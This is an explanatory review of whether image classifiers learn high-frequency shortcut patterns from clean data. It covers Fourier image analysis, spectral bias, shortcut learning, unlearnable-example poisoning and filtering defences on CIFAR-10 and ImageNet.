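# Do neural networks learn high-frequency shortcut patterns from clean data, and how would one test it?

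## What the question asks: frequency, shortcuts and clean data

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable weights. Training tunes these weights until the outputs match the labels on a large set of example pictures. The labels don't specify which features of a picture the network should use, so the network may rely on the outline of an animal, the colour of the sky behind it, or a faint grain that a person would not notice.

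Neural networks certainly learn fine, nearly invisible patterns when someone adds them to the training images. Researchers have made "unlearnable examples" by adding small perturbations linked to the labels, and networks trained on these images fail on ordinary pictures. It is less clear whether networks also learn such patterns from unaltered images, and whether they rely on them more than on the coarser content that people use. The question concerns image classification. Image generation and object detection raise different frequency problems.

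Most of the relevant experiments use CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, two public datasets that Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) describe in *Spectral Bias in Practice*. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes of animals and objects. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and networks usually receive its images at 224 by 224 pixels. Most of the networks are convolutional networks or transformers. A convolutional network slides small filters, each a grid of weights a few pixels wide, across the image and passes their responses to further layers of filters. A transformer cuts the image into patches and combines information from all the patches at every layer.

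### The Fourier transform of an image

Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness or colour alternates across an image. Coarse shapes are low-frequency and fine detail is high-frequency. The tool for separating them is the two-dimensional Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. For a grey image of n by n pixels, with brightness x(a, b) at column a and row b, the transform is

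$$F(u,v)=\sum_{a=0}^{n-1}\sum_{b=0}^{n-1}x(a,b)\,e^{-2\pi i(ua+vb)/n}$$

Each F(u, v) is a complex number that describes the wave completing u cycles across the image and v cycles down it. Its size, the amplitude, gives the wave's strength, and its angle, the phase, gives the position of the crests. An inverse transform returns the original pixels exactly.

Three patches of 4 by 4 pixels show how this works. Each has an average brightness of 0.5, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

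| Patch | Brightness values | Non-zero coefficients | Distance from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat grey | 0.5 everywhere | F(0,0) = 8 | 0 |
| Slow gradient, light to dark and back | every row 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5 | F(0,0) = 8, F(1,0) = F(−1,0) = 4 | 1 |
| One-pixel checkerboard | rows alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 1 | F(0,0) = 8, F(2,2) = 8 | 2.83 |

The coefficient F(0,0) is the sum of all the pixels, so it is the same for all three images. The gradient adds one slow wave, which appears twice because the transform of any real image has mirror symmetry. The checkerboard alternates as fast as a pixel grid allows, and the exponential at (2, 2) matches this pattern. It equals +1 on every white pixel and −1 on every black one, so the sum is 8 × 1 − 8 × 0 = 8. A gradient that ran from light to dark without returning to light would also contain some higher frequencies, because the transform treats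 the right edge of the image as joined to the left, and the jump between them acts as a sharp change in brightness.

To split an image by frequency, we put F(0,0) in the centre, keep the coefficients inside a circle of radius r around it, set the rest to zero and transform back. This gives the low-frequency part. The coefficients outside the circle give the high-frequency part, and the two parts add up to the original image. *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) defines the split this way and applies it to each colour channel separately. With r = 1.5, the checkerboard above splits into a flat grey patch and a pattern of +0.5 and −0.5, while the gradient has no high-frequency part.

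A low-pass filter keeps only the coefficients inside the circle, and a high-pass filter keeps only those outside it. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) uses a square instead of a circle. A hard cutoff leaves ripples beside edges, so *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* (Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues, 2024) uses a filter that fades out gradually, which makes neighbouring bands overlap slightly.

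A bigger problem is that "high" has no fixed meaning. On a CIFAR-10 image, a low-pass filter with a radius of 4 keeps 49 of the 1,024 frequencies, and one with a radius of 12 keeps 441. The "high-frequency part" at radius 4 therefore contains about 95% of the spectrum, including much detail that people see easily. Two experiments can disagree about "high frequencies" only because they used different cutoffs. A suitable cutoff also varies between images. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) sets it separately for each image, at the smallest radius that holds a chosen share of the energy, because textured scenes need a wider low-frequency core than uniform ones. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) notes that earlier work defined high-frequency components only broadly, and reports that even within the lower half of the spectrum, both lower and higher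 components contribute to CIFAR-10 classification.

### Where natural images keep their energy

The energy at a frequency is the square of its amplitude, and in photographs it falls steeply as frequency rises. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, measured this in six photographs of scenes in England and Greece without buildings or roads. Amplitude fell roughly as 1/f, where f is the spatial frequency, so energy fell roughly as 1/f². The sample was small, and Field named scenes that would break the rule, such as a field of grass or the night sky. Later measurements support the rule as an average. Simoncelli and Olshausen (2001), in *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation*, review estimates of the energy exponent, which are typically near 2.

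The falloff occurs partly because neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually belong to the same surface and have similar brightness, so rapid alternation is uncommon. Researchers disagree about why it follows this particular law. Simoncelli and Olshausen list three possible explanations: the visual world's similarity across scales, the presence of edges (whose own spectrum falls as 1/f²), and the distribution of the sizes and distances of objects.

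Field added a qualification that summaries tend to omit: under a 1/f² law, every octave, or doubling of frequency, holds about the same energy. Each octave covers four times as many frequencies as the one below it, but each frequency holds about a quarter of the energy. High frequencies are therefore individually weak but together hold a substantial share of the energy. On a 32 by 32 grid, an exact 1/f² law would put a little over half of the energy, excluding the average brightness, inside radius 4 and spread the rest over some 970 other frequencies.

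Real datasets look at least as lopsided. Yin and colleagues found that the average CIFAR-10 spectrum is concentrated at low frequencies, and *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (2023) describes high-frequency amplitudes in several natural-image datasets as almost negligible. This is why removing much of the spectrum makes little difference to what a person can recognise. *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities* (2017) filtered CIFAR-10 images and photographs of house numbers, and the objects stayed recognisable despite visible damage.

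Energy measures a band's contrast, not its usefulness for classification, so a band with very little energy can still differ reliably between cats and trucks. Energy also doesn't capture everything in a band, because it depends on the amplitudes and ignores the phases. In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) combine the amplitudes of a snake photograph with the phases of a bird photograph, and the result looks like a noisy bird.

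### A second meaning of "frequency"

In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a network to reproduce a sum of sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network learned the low-frequency waves first, even when the high-frequency ones were larger, a tendency the paper calls spectral bias. This well-known result might at first suggest that networks should be slow to learn faint high-frequency patterns in images.

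The inference fails because "frequency" is used in two different senses. Spectral bias concerns function frequency, which is how rapidly the network's output changes as its input changes. *Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports the same low-to-high order on image datasets and states explicitly that this does not refer to image frequency. *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2024) still warned that misconceptions about the two were widespread.

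The checkerboard makes the difference concrete. Consider a detector that adds up the pixels with alternating signs:

$$s(x)=\sum_{a,b}(-1)^{a+b}\,x(a,b)$$

The score is 0 for the flat patch and the gradient, and 8 for the checkerboard. The checkerboard has the highest possible spatial frequency, but the function is simple and linear, so doubling the checkerboard's strength doubles the score, with no oscillation. A convolutional network could build this detector from a single two-by-two filter. Conversely, a function that outputs the sine of 1,000 times the average brightness depends only on F(0,0), the lowest spatial frequency, but its output oscillates rapidly as the image brightens.

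The low energy of natural images at high frequencies even helps the checkerboard detector, because there is little image content to mask the pattern. In a rough calculation that assumes an exact 1/f² law, the content of a 32 by 32 image whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.2 gives a checkerboard score of about 2 in magnitude. Adding a checkerboard that moves every pixel up or down by one step in 255, far too little to see, shifts the score by 4. A slow wave of the same height, with one cycle across the image, changes its coefficient by 2 against a background of about 45. Real images don't follow the law exactly, but the contrast is large enough to remain even if they deviate from it considerably.

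So spectral bias alone does not rule out high-frequency shortcuts, but the two kinds of frequency can still be related in practice. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues blurred the training labels by an amount that oscillated along a chosen direction in the space of images, and CIFAR-10 networks fitted the oscillation most readily along the low spatial frequencies common in natural images. As He and colleagues point out, which spatial frequencies a network learns first depends on the dataset, and the low ones often dominate in photographs. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) measures a network's preference for simple functions by the share of its sensitivity that falls on low spatial frequencies. That measure may work on ordinary photographs, but it would give the linear checkerboard detector the worst possible score for simplicity.

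### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the term "shortcut" its usual meaning, a pattern that predicts the label in the training distribution but is not what the task is about, so it fails when conditions change. The paper's toy example is a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network learned to classify by location, so it did no better than random guessing on test images where location no longer predicted the label.

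One pneumonia detector worked well on X-rays from the hospitals that supplied its training data but much worse on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others. An ordinary test set cannot reveal this shortcut, because researchers draw it at random from the same pool as the training images, so the same correlation holds there. They need an out-of-distribution test, which uses images that differ systematically from the training images.

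The definition of a shortcut does not depend on frequency. If most photographs of aeroplanes show blue sky, a blue background predicts "aeroplane" but fails for an aeroplane in a hangar. That broad patch of colour is a pattern of very low spatial frequency. Geirhos and colleagues list high-frequency patterns almost invisible to people among the shortcuts found in deep learning, along with backgrounds and object textures.

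Conversely, much high-frequency content is relevant to the task. A zebra's stripes and a cat's fur are fine detail in a small or distant picture, and sharp outlines also need high frequencies. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) examines fifteen units in one layer of InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. These units respond where a finely textured region meets a smooth one, such as a hummingbird's feathers against a blurred background, and they mainly help later layers find the boundaries of objects. Several other networks contain similar units. Evidence that a classifier depends on high frequencies is therefore not enough to show that it depends on a shortcut.

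The line between a shortcut and the intended solution is partly a human decision. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution depends on who is judging, and for most labels nobody could write it down. Some cases are easy, such as camera sensor noise, which no one thinks is part of what defines a cat.

### Clean and poisoned data

Training images are poisoned if someone has planted a pattern in them, usually one linked to the labels, and clean otherwise. Clean images can still contain artefacts. Cameras, scanners, compression and resizing all leave faint regularities, known as acquisition traces, which can correlate with the labels by accident. If most of the dog pictures in a collection came from one model of phone and most of the cat pictures from another, the phone's trace would predict the label.

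Such a collection still counts as clean, because the question is what networks learn without an adversary. Accidental traces are among the most likely sources of high-frequency shortcuts, so a definition that excluded them would settle much of the question in advance. Data with the hospital token also counts as clean, because whoever added the token wasn't trying to mislead a network.

### Four claims in one

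"Networks learn high-frequency shortcuts from clean data" bundles together several claims that need different evidence.

The presence claim is that high-frequency patterns in clean data predict the labels. One can test this by training a network on only the high-frequency part of unaltered images and measuring its accuracy on new images filtered the same way. Ramesh and colleagues did something close to this on ImageNet. They kept only spatial frequencies from 30 to 45, which made the images unrecognisable to people, but a network trained on them still labelled more than 65% of test images correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing. These frequencies clearly contain information about the label, but the result doesn't show whether that information comes from features such as fur and outlines or from something accidental.

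The use claim is that networks trained in the ordinary way, on whole images, rely on these patterns. To test it, the experimenter trains a network as usual, then changes the high-frequency part of a test image and observes the effect on the output. Ramesh and colleagues also ran this kind of test, and concluded that networks trained on the original images mostly used low frequencies, where the images have the most energy. This is consistent with their other result, because their data carried much the same label information in many frequency bands, and a network that gets it from one band can do without another. However, a filtered image looks unlike anything in the training set, and accuracy may drop for that reason alone. A more informative test is to give a cat picture the high-frequency part of a truck picture and check whether the answer moves towards "truck".

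The preference claim, which is stronger, is that networks favour high-frequency patterns over coarse patterns that predict the label equally well. Testing it requires patterns with the same predictive value, meaning how accurately a pattern alone determines the label. If a fine pattern is right every time and a coarse one four times in five, a network that follows the fine one may simply be following the better predictor. After training the network on matched patterns, the experimenter shows it test images in which the two patterns indicate different labels and checks which label it predicts. The result can also depend on availability, meaning how easily a network can extract a pattern, for instance because of its size or contrast. A network may fail to use a coarse pattern merely because it was too faint, so a convincing experiment would vary the contrast of both patterns.

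The last claim, the harm claim, is that this reliance makes networks fail when conditions change. Testing it requires an out-of-distribution test that breaks the link between the fine pattern and the label but leaves the objects unchanged, such as new photographs of the same classes from a different camera. A fall in accuracy alone would not show that the pattern is responsible, because a new camera also changes colours and sharpness. The fall should also be larger for networks that rely more on the pattern, or shrink when training removes the pattern.

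A shortcut can reduce a network's accuracy only if the network uses it, but the network need not prefer it to other features. A network that classifies nine pictures out of ten by shape and the tenth by sensor noise can still misclassify the tenth when the camera changes. A preference for fine patterns can also be harmless if a new camera still records those patterns, such as zebra stripes.

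## Poisoned training sets and the suspicion they raise

Much of the suspicion that networks rely on fine, invisible patterns comes from experiments that planted such patterns on purpose, usually to protect privacy. Companies collect photographs from the web to train classifiers, and someone who objects might want to publish pictures that look normal but are useless as training data. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method for this, and later work still uses it as a baseline. The paper's introduction describes it as well established that networks capture more of the high-frequency components of their data. This claim about clean data helped motivate the poison, so citing the poison's success as independent evidence for the claim risks circular reasoning.

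### Making images unlearnable

Training lowers a network's loss, a number that measures how badly its outputs fit the labels. If a perturbation has already brought the loss on an image close to zero, the network has almost nothing left to learn from that image. Huang and colleagues therefore searched for perturbations that make the labels easier to predict:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

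Here x is a training image with label y, δ is its perturbation, f is a network with weights θ, L is the loss, and E is the average over the training set. The condition under the inner minimum limits the change in each pixel value to at most ε. Huang and colleagues set ε to 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness, which researchers usually treat as imperceptible. Both minimisations lower the same loss, whereas an adversarial attack looks for a small change that raises it.

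The search alternates between two steps. First, a helper network trains briefly on the perturbed images. Then the program nudges every pixel value in the direction that lowers the helper's loss and trims any change that exceeds the limit. The two steps repeat until the helper makes almost no errors. The owner then publishes the perturbed images, and anyone who trains a new network on them gets a poor classifier.

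ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, reached 94.77% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images after clean training and 19.93% after training on the perturbed set. Guessing would give 10%. The perturbations also lowered the accuracy of networks other than the helper, with DenseNet-121 falling from 95.04% to 20.25%. On 100 ImageNet classes, using one shared perturbation per class cut ResNet-18's accuracy from 76.52% to 2.70%.

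The optimisation is not strictly necessary. Huang and colleagues also drew one random noise pattern per class and added it to every training image of that class. The network learned useful content at first, but its accuracy on ordinary images collapsed after about 15 epochs (passes through the training set). Random noise drawn afresh for each image didn't cause this collapse, because it didn't predict the label. This strengthens the suspicion about clean data, because an accidental pattern could be consistent within a class even though nobody optimised it.

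A collapse in accuracy doesn't prove that the network has learned to use the perturbation, because the perturbation might only have disrupted training. To check, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, moved perturbations from training images onto randomly chosen clean test images and measured how often the network predicted the class each perturbation came from. It did so 96.36% of the time with their own method, but only 17.97% of the time with a variant of error-minimising noise built to withstand stronger defences, even though training on that noise had also ruined accuracy on ordinary images. Most of the methods they tested produced a signal that the network still followed on other images.

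### Why a faint pattern can win

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Consider a pattern p that moves each of them up or down by 8/255. Its length, in the ordinary geometric sense, is

$$\|p\|=\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072}\approx 1.74$$

A detector matched to the pattern p has weights w = p/‖p‖ and responds to an image x with the weighted sum w·x. Adding the pattern raises the response by 1.74, whatever the image shows. A change of 8/255 in one pixel value is much smaller than that pixel's natural variation, but the detector adds up 3,072 such changes, each of which raises the response.

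A shift of 1.74 stands out only if it is large compared with how much w·x varies among unaltered images. The table gives rough values of this spread for three patterns. They are illustrative, not measurements, and assume pixel values with a standard deviation of 0.2, energy that follows an exact 1/f² law, and the same content in all three colour channels.

| Planted pattern, ±8/255 at every value | Assumed natural spread of the response | Shift, in standard deviations |
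|---|---|---|
| One-pixel checkerboard | 0.11 | 16 |
| Random signs | 0.20 | 9 |
| Left half brighter, right half darker | 2.2 | 0.8 |

As with the fainter checkerboard in the previous section, natural image content barely masks the fine patterns but swamps the coarse one. A later section covers how a pattern's size affects how quickly a network learns it.

The table understates how detectable coarse patterns are, because the matched detector is not the best possible one. If the two halves of an image meet at a sharp seam, a detector that compares the pixels on either side of the seam does better, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values. Colour also helps, because the red, green and blue channels of a photograph tend to rise and fall together. A broad patch that is slightly redder and less green therefore stands out more than one that is slightly brighter.

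### Simple patterns, both fine and coarse

By 2021 researchers had several methods for making data unlearnable, with different objectives. To find what the methods had in common, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, trained a linear classifier on the perturbations alone, giving each one the label of its image. A linear classifier scores each class with one weighted sum of the pixel values, so it can classify every example correctly only if flat boundaries separate the classes, a property called linear separability. The classifier reached 100% training accuracy on the perturbations from three of the four methods, and 100% or 91.5% on two versions of the fourth. On clean CIFAR-10 images it reached 49.9%.

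To check whether linear separability was enough to ruin training, Yu and colleagues built linearly separable perturbations (LSP) without using a network. They chose a random corner of a high-dimensional cube for each class, scattered points around it, enlarged each coordinate into a block of 8 by 8 pixels, and scaled the result down until it was hard to see. This took less than three seconds, compared with nearly eight hours for error-minimising noise on the ImageNet subset. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with LSP was 13.54% accurate on ordinary images.

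The pattern is one of the best-known examples of an invisible planted shortcut, and its blocks make it mostly low-frequency, with sharp edges. In a rough calculation that treats the block values as independent, about four-fifths of the energy of a pattern made of 8-pixel blocks lies below four cycles across or down the image. When Yu and colleagues skipped the enlargement and gave every pixel its own value, the attack failed because the random cropping and flipping in standard training disrupted the pattern.

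Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, compared coarse and fine patterns more cleanly. In one dataset they gave each CIFAR-10 class its own pattern of four 16-by-16-pixel blocks, and in another its own pixel-by-pixel noise. Both perturbations stayed within 8/255. ResNet-18 reached 10.32% test accuracy after training on the blocks and 10.03% after training on the noise. A network will learn either kind of pattern when it is perfectly consistent within each class.

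Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also found that a planted pattern can be an effective poison without being linearly separable. In their autoregressive perturbations, each class has its own rule relating nearby pixel values. A linear classifier reached 39.58% accuracy on these perturbations, below its 53.88% on clean images, yet a ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned images scored 13.77% on clean ones. A small two-layer convolutional network can separate the perturbations because its filters respond to relations between neighbouring pixels wherever they occur. It is therefore more accurate to describe effective poisons as simple for the network than as linearly separable.

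### Filtering the poisoned images

The most direct evidence about frequency comes from Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, who applied a low-pass filter to poisoned images before training on them. On the scale that the paper uses for its own frequency split, the filter keeps everything up to 8 cycles on a CIFAR-10 image, or 197 of the 1,024 frequencies. The results for ResNet-18, as accuracy on clean test images, are:

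| Perturbation in the training images | No filter | Low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.66% | 90.41% |
| LSP | 13.54% | 54.16% |
| Transferable unlearnable examples | 10.03% | 52.16% |
| Game-theoretic unlearnable examples | 13.25% | 41.97% |
| Provably unlearnable examples | 10.62% | 23.60% |
| Error-minimising noise | 16.42% | 23.56% |
| FUSE | 9.41% | 10.13% |

Cai and colleagues conclude that the effective part of existing perturbations lies mainly in the high frequencies. The first three methods in the table fit this reasonably well, since filtering undoes about half of the damage, but it undoes much less for error-minimising noise and provably unlearnable examples. The results also vary by dataset. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, filtering raised the accuracy for provably unlearnable examples from 2.62% to 56.23%, close to the 63.20% for clean filtered images.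 On photographs of house numbers, accuracy after filtering was no higher than 23% for any of the five older methods, compared with 95.93% for clean filtered data.

Some of the comparisons may also mix results from different experiments. The unfiltered figures for LSP and error-minimising noise exactly match those in the original papers, which suggests that they were taken from those papers and not from new training runs. Other groups got higher accuracy when they trained ResNet-18 on LSP images. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues report 25.75%, and Liu and colleagues report 23.92%. The recovery to 54.16% would still be large from either of those figures.

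By the same rough calculation as before, this filter removes only about a tenth of the energy of a pattern made of 8-pixel blocks, yet with LSP it restored some 30 to 40 points of accuracy. The network probably relied heavily on the sharp seams between blocks, which the filter smooths away. The coarse part of the pattern that survived still did harm, since accuracy remained 36 points below that of clean filtered images.

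Properties other than high frequency also matter, including colour. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, grey-scale augmentation, which removes colour from the training images, raised accuracy for error-minimising noise from 24.82% to 89.15%, about the same as for clean grey images. For LSP, it raised accuracy from 23.92% to 82.79%. These networks had learned a faint colour pattern at least as much as a finely detailed one. The effect of JPEG compression, which stores fine detail less precisely, also varied widely between methods. At a quality setting of 50, accuracy was 86.53% for autoregressive perturbations but 34.72% for LSP.

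FUSE makes poison that survives filtering. A small network generates the perturbations, and at each step the program removes a random band of frequencies, so the remaining bands must be enough to fool the helper classifier. Another term in the objective rewards spreading the energy across the spectrum. A ResNet-18 trained on the resulting images does no better than guessing, with or without the low-pass filter, so low-frequency perturbations can be effective too.

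When Cai and colleagues switched off the random removal of bands, the perturbations still worked on unfiltered images (11.13% accuracy), but accuracy after filtering rose to 57.35%. Without the constraint, the optimisation had produced patterns that depend on high frequencies. This is moderately good evidence that such patterns are the easiest to plant within a tight limit on pixel changes, as the detector calculation would predict. However, the patterns in clean photographs are not produced by an optimiser free to choose any pattern within that limit, so the result is not direct evidence about them.

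### Where the poison has little effect

Networks trained on poisoned images can learn real content before they come to rely on the planted pattern. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy*, tracked ResNet-18 during training on unlearnable CIFAR-10. Accuracy on ordinary images rose along with training accuracy for the first three epochs, then dropped sharply as training accuracy shot up.

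Networks trained on poisoned data can still retain useful features. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues froze every layer of their poisoned networks except the last, which they retrained on 5,000 clean images. An untrained network with random weights reached 35.97% accuracy when its last layer was trained the same way. Networks poisoned with one random noise pattern per class reached 66.79%, and those poisoned with autoregressive perturbations reached 58.73%. These are the best results from any point in training, and for both of these poisons the useful features were strongest in the early epochs. Networks poisoned with class-wise error-minimising noise reached only 34.09%, which suggests they had almost no useful features to recover.

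Partial poisoning barely hurts accuracy. When Huang and colleagues perturbed 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images, ResNet-18 scored 86.85%, slightly better than the 84.30% it reached when trained on the clean 20% alone. Cai and colleagues saw the same even at 90%. Liu and colleagues explain this with a short calculation. Let α be the poisoned share of the training images, and let g_c and g_u be the gradients of the average loss on clean and poisoned images, meaning the directions in which changing the weights raises each loss fastest. One training step of size η then changes the loss on clean images by approximately

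$$-\eta\,g_c\cdot\big[\alpha\,g_u+(1-\alpha)\,g_c\big]$$

Liu and colleagues assume that the two gradients are perpendicular, and they checked this empirically. In that case, the product g_c · g_u is zero and the change becomes −η(1−α)‖g_c‖². The poisoned images slow learning from the clean ones but don't push it in the wrong direction. Accuracy falls only once too few clean images remain.

Partial poisoning shows that a pattern in some of the training images need not stop a network from learning real content, but it leaves open whether the network has learned the pattern as well. The tests measure accuracy on images without the pattern, and a network could score well on them while using the pattern where it appears and the content elsewhere. Backdoor attacks work on this principle. The attacker adds a trigger to some of the training images, and the network then classifies normal pictures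 correctly but gives the attacker's chosen label to pictures that contain the trigger. Accidental patterns, which would rarely mark every image in a collection, could likewise be learned without lowering accuracy on images that lack them.

Pretraining weakens the poison further. Dang and colleagues found that the shallow layers, those nearest the input, matter most. A network resisted the poison better when its shallow layers were copied from a clean-trained network and frozen than when its deep layers were. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, extended this to networks pretrained on a large dataset and then trained further on poisoned CIFAR-10. With autoregressive perturbations, ResNet-18, which has four main blocks of layers, reached 13.91% accuracy with no blocks frozen, 12.41% with the two deepest frozen, and 79.27% with the two shallowest frozen.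 Clean data gave 90.54% with the two shallowest frozen. Freezing these two blocks helped less against error-minimising noise, raising accuracy from 18.47% to 64.93%.

They interpret the shallow pretrained layers as a filter that passes on the structure of natural objects and suppresses noise that doesn't fit it. If that is right, it is mild evidence against the idea that ordinary training fills the first layers with detectors for any faint regularity. The frozen layers, which learned from natural images, don't respond strongly to the planted patterns, but they could still respond to fine patterns that occur in those images.

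Cai and colleagues report an even smaller effect on CLIP, a large model pretrained to match images with captions. They trained only the last stage of its image encoder on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 90.52% with clean images, 90.44% with LSP and 86.24% with FUSE. This is a weak test of the poison because the model already scored 79.21% before this training, and most of its layers were frozen.

### From poisoned data to clean data

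Yu and colleagues wrote that their results suggest shortcut learning is more widespread than people had believed. For planted patterns this is fair. Extending it to high-frequency shortcuts in clean data takes an argument with several steps, roughly as follows:

1. Networks rely on a faint planted pattern when it predicts the labels.
2. The planted patterns that work are high-frequency.
3. Networks therefore tend to rely on high-frequency patterns whenever these predict the labels.
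4. Clean images contain high-frequency patterns that predict the labels about as easily and reliably.
5. Networks trained on clean images therefore rely on them.

The evidence for the opening claim is strong. Many groups have reproduced the collapse in accuracy across datasets and network types, and the transplanted perturbations show that the networks follow the pattern in most cases. The claim holds when the pattern marks every training image and all the network's layers are trained, but it weakens considerably when the network has pretrained, frozen layers.

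Only some of the effective patterns are high-frequency. Filtering disables some poisons but has little effect on others, colour carries much of the signal in at least two, and large blocks damage training as much as pixel-scale noise does. The experiments support a tendency for networks to use patterns that are easy to extract and highly consistent, at any spatial frequency. High-frequency patterns meet these criteria more easily at a given size because natural images contain little competing content at those frequencies. The experiments do not test whether networks prefer high-frequency patterns, since the coarser content that competed with the planted pattern was harder to learn and less perfectly tied to the labels.

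Poisoning experiments do not show that networks learn such patterns from clean images, because the experimenter supplies the pattern rather than examining what unaltered photographs contain. A planted pattern appears in every training image and always matches the label, and in the optimised versions a program has searched for the change that is easiest for a network to learn. An accidental pattern would normally appear in only some images and match the label more often than chance, but not always.

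The linear classifiers also give some indirect evidence about clean data. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained one on whole poisoned images, it reached 100% accuracy for LSP and for every class-wise poison they tested, but only about 54% on clean CIFAR-10. If clean CIFAR-10 images carried a fixed pattern per class as strong and regular as those poisons, the linear classifier would have detected it. But the check misses subtler patterns. The linear classifier also scored about 54% on images with autoregressive perturbations, even though those perturbations ruined ResNet-18's test accuracy. Clean images could therefore carry a regular relation between neighbouring pixels, such as a camera or resizing step might leave, without this check revealing it.

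Poisons made from adversarial perturbations are more closely connected to clean data than other poisons, because the perturbations come from a network already trained on unaltered images and reflect what it learned. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues retrained the last layer of networks trained on these poisons, accuracy reached 69.99%, the highest among the poisons they tested on ResNet-18. The perturbations apparently contained features that also help to classify real pictures. The experiments with relabelled adversarial images test this idea directly.

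## Splitting CIFAR-10 images into low and high frequencies: Wang and colleagues, 2020

One way to test what networks learn from clean data is to train them on unaltered images, then split the test images by frequency. Wang and colleagues did this in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, now the usual citation for the idea that networks rely on fine detail people cannot see. They hypothesize that in any finite collection of images, some high-frequency patterns correlate with the content that people label. Training favors any pattern that lowers the loss, so a network may learn these patterns along with the visible content.

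Wang and colleagues trained their base network, a ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs. They used the optimiser Adam, which updates each weight with its own step size. They left out batch normalisation, which ResNet-18 normally includes, so that they could add it later and compare. The base network reached 85.6% accuracy on ordinary test images, about nine points below the clean-trained ResNet-18 in the unlearnable-examples work. They split images with a circular cutoff of radius r, set to 4, 8, 12 or 16.

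### From human vision to a trade-off

The paper's theoretical argument assumes that people perceive only the low-frequency part of an image, while a network perceives both the low- and high-frequency parts. A person would therefore give an image x and its low-frequency part x_l the same label y. The argument also assumes that, for a given network f, f(x) and f(x_l) differ for at least one image x.

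From this Wang and colleagues derive a trade-off: the network cannot classify that image both accurately and robustly. "Robustly" means that the answer stays correct for every image within a distance ε of x. The proof takes one step. If f(x) = y, then f(x_l) ≠ y, so x_l is a misclassified image, and it lies within the permitted distance whenever

$$\varepsilon\ \ge\ d(x,x_l)$$

The derivation is valid, but the condition on ε makes the result weak. Robustness research mostly concerns changes too small to see, and deleting a whole band of frequencies usually changes an image more. With an exact 1/f² law and pixel values with a standard deviation of 0.2, removing everything beyond radius 12 changes a typical pixel by about 0.07, or 18 of the 255 brightness steps. The usual limit for an imperceptible perturbation is 8 steps. Real CIFAR-10 images may have less energy at these frequencies, which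 would lower the estimate, but pixels beside sharp edges change by much more than is typical. The result also guarantees only one such image per network, and a trade-off would need many to noticeably affect average accuracy.

The assumption about people makes the network's answer on x_l a mistake, although the algebra does not depend on it. If filtering had made a cat unrecognisable, a different answer would be reasonable. Wang and colleagues support the assumption with example pictures but did not test human viewers. The assumption is plausible at radius 12 or 16, where filtered images look much like the originals, but not at radius 4, where the filter also removes detail that people see easily.

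Experiments with people suggest that the assumption is also wrong about which frequencies matter. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, asked 14 people to sort ImageNet pictures into 16 categories after adding noise to one octave of frequencies at a time. Noise disrupted recognition most between 28 and 56 cycles per image, in the middle of the tested range, and less at higher and lower frequencies. The 76 networks given the same test were sensitive to a band two to four times as wide, which extended both above and below the human one. These numbers do not apply to CIFAR-10, whose images can hold at most 16 cycles from one side to the other. The results do support the broader point that networks respond to some high frequencies that people hardly use, but, contrary to the assumption, networks also respond to low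 frequencies that people hardly use.

### Eight test images

The paper's best-known figure shows eight CIFAR-10 test images (two ships, a frog, a car, a bird, a truck, a cat and an aeroplane), each split at radius 12. The network classified every whole image correctly. It also classified the high-frequency parts correctly, though they look mostly black to a person, and misclassified the low-frequency parts, though they look almost like the originals.

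Hand-picked examples can prove that such cases exist, which is enough for the trade-off argument. These eight also make it unlikely that the network simply gives the same default answer to every dark, unfamiliar picture, because that answer would be right for only one class and the pictures come from seven. But they cannot show how common the effect is. In a blog post about the paper, Wang and colleagues report about 600 such images, which would be 6% of the CIFAR-10 test set.

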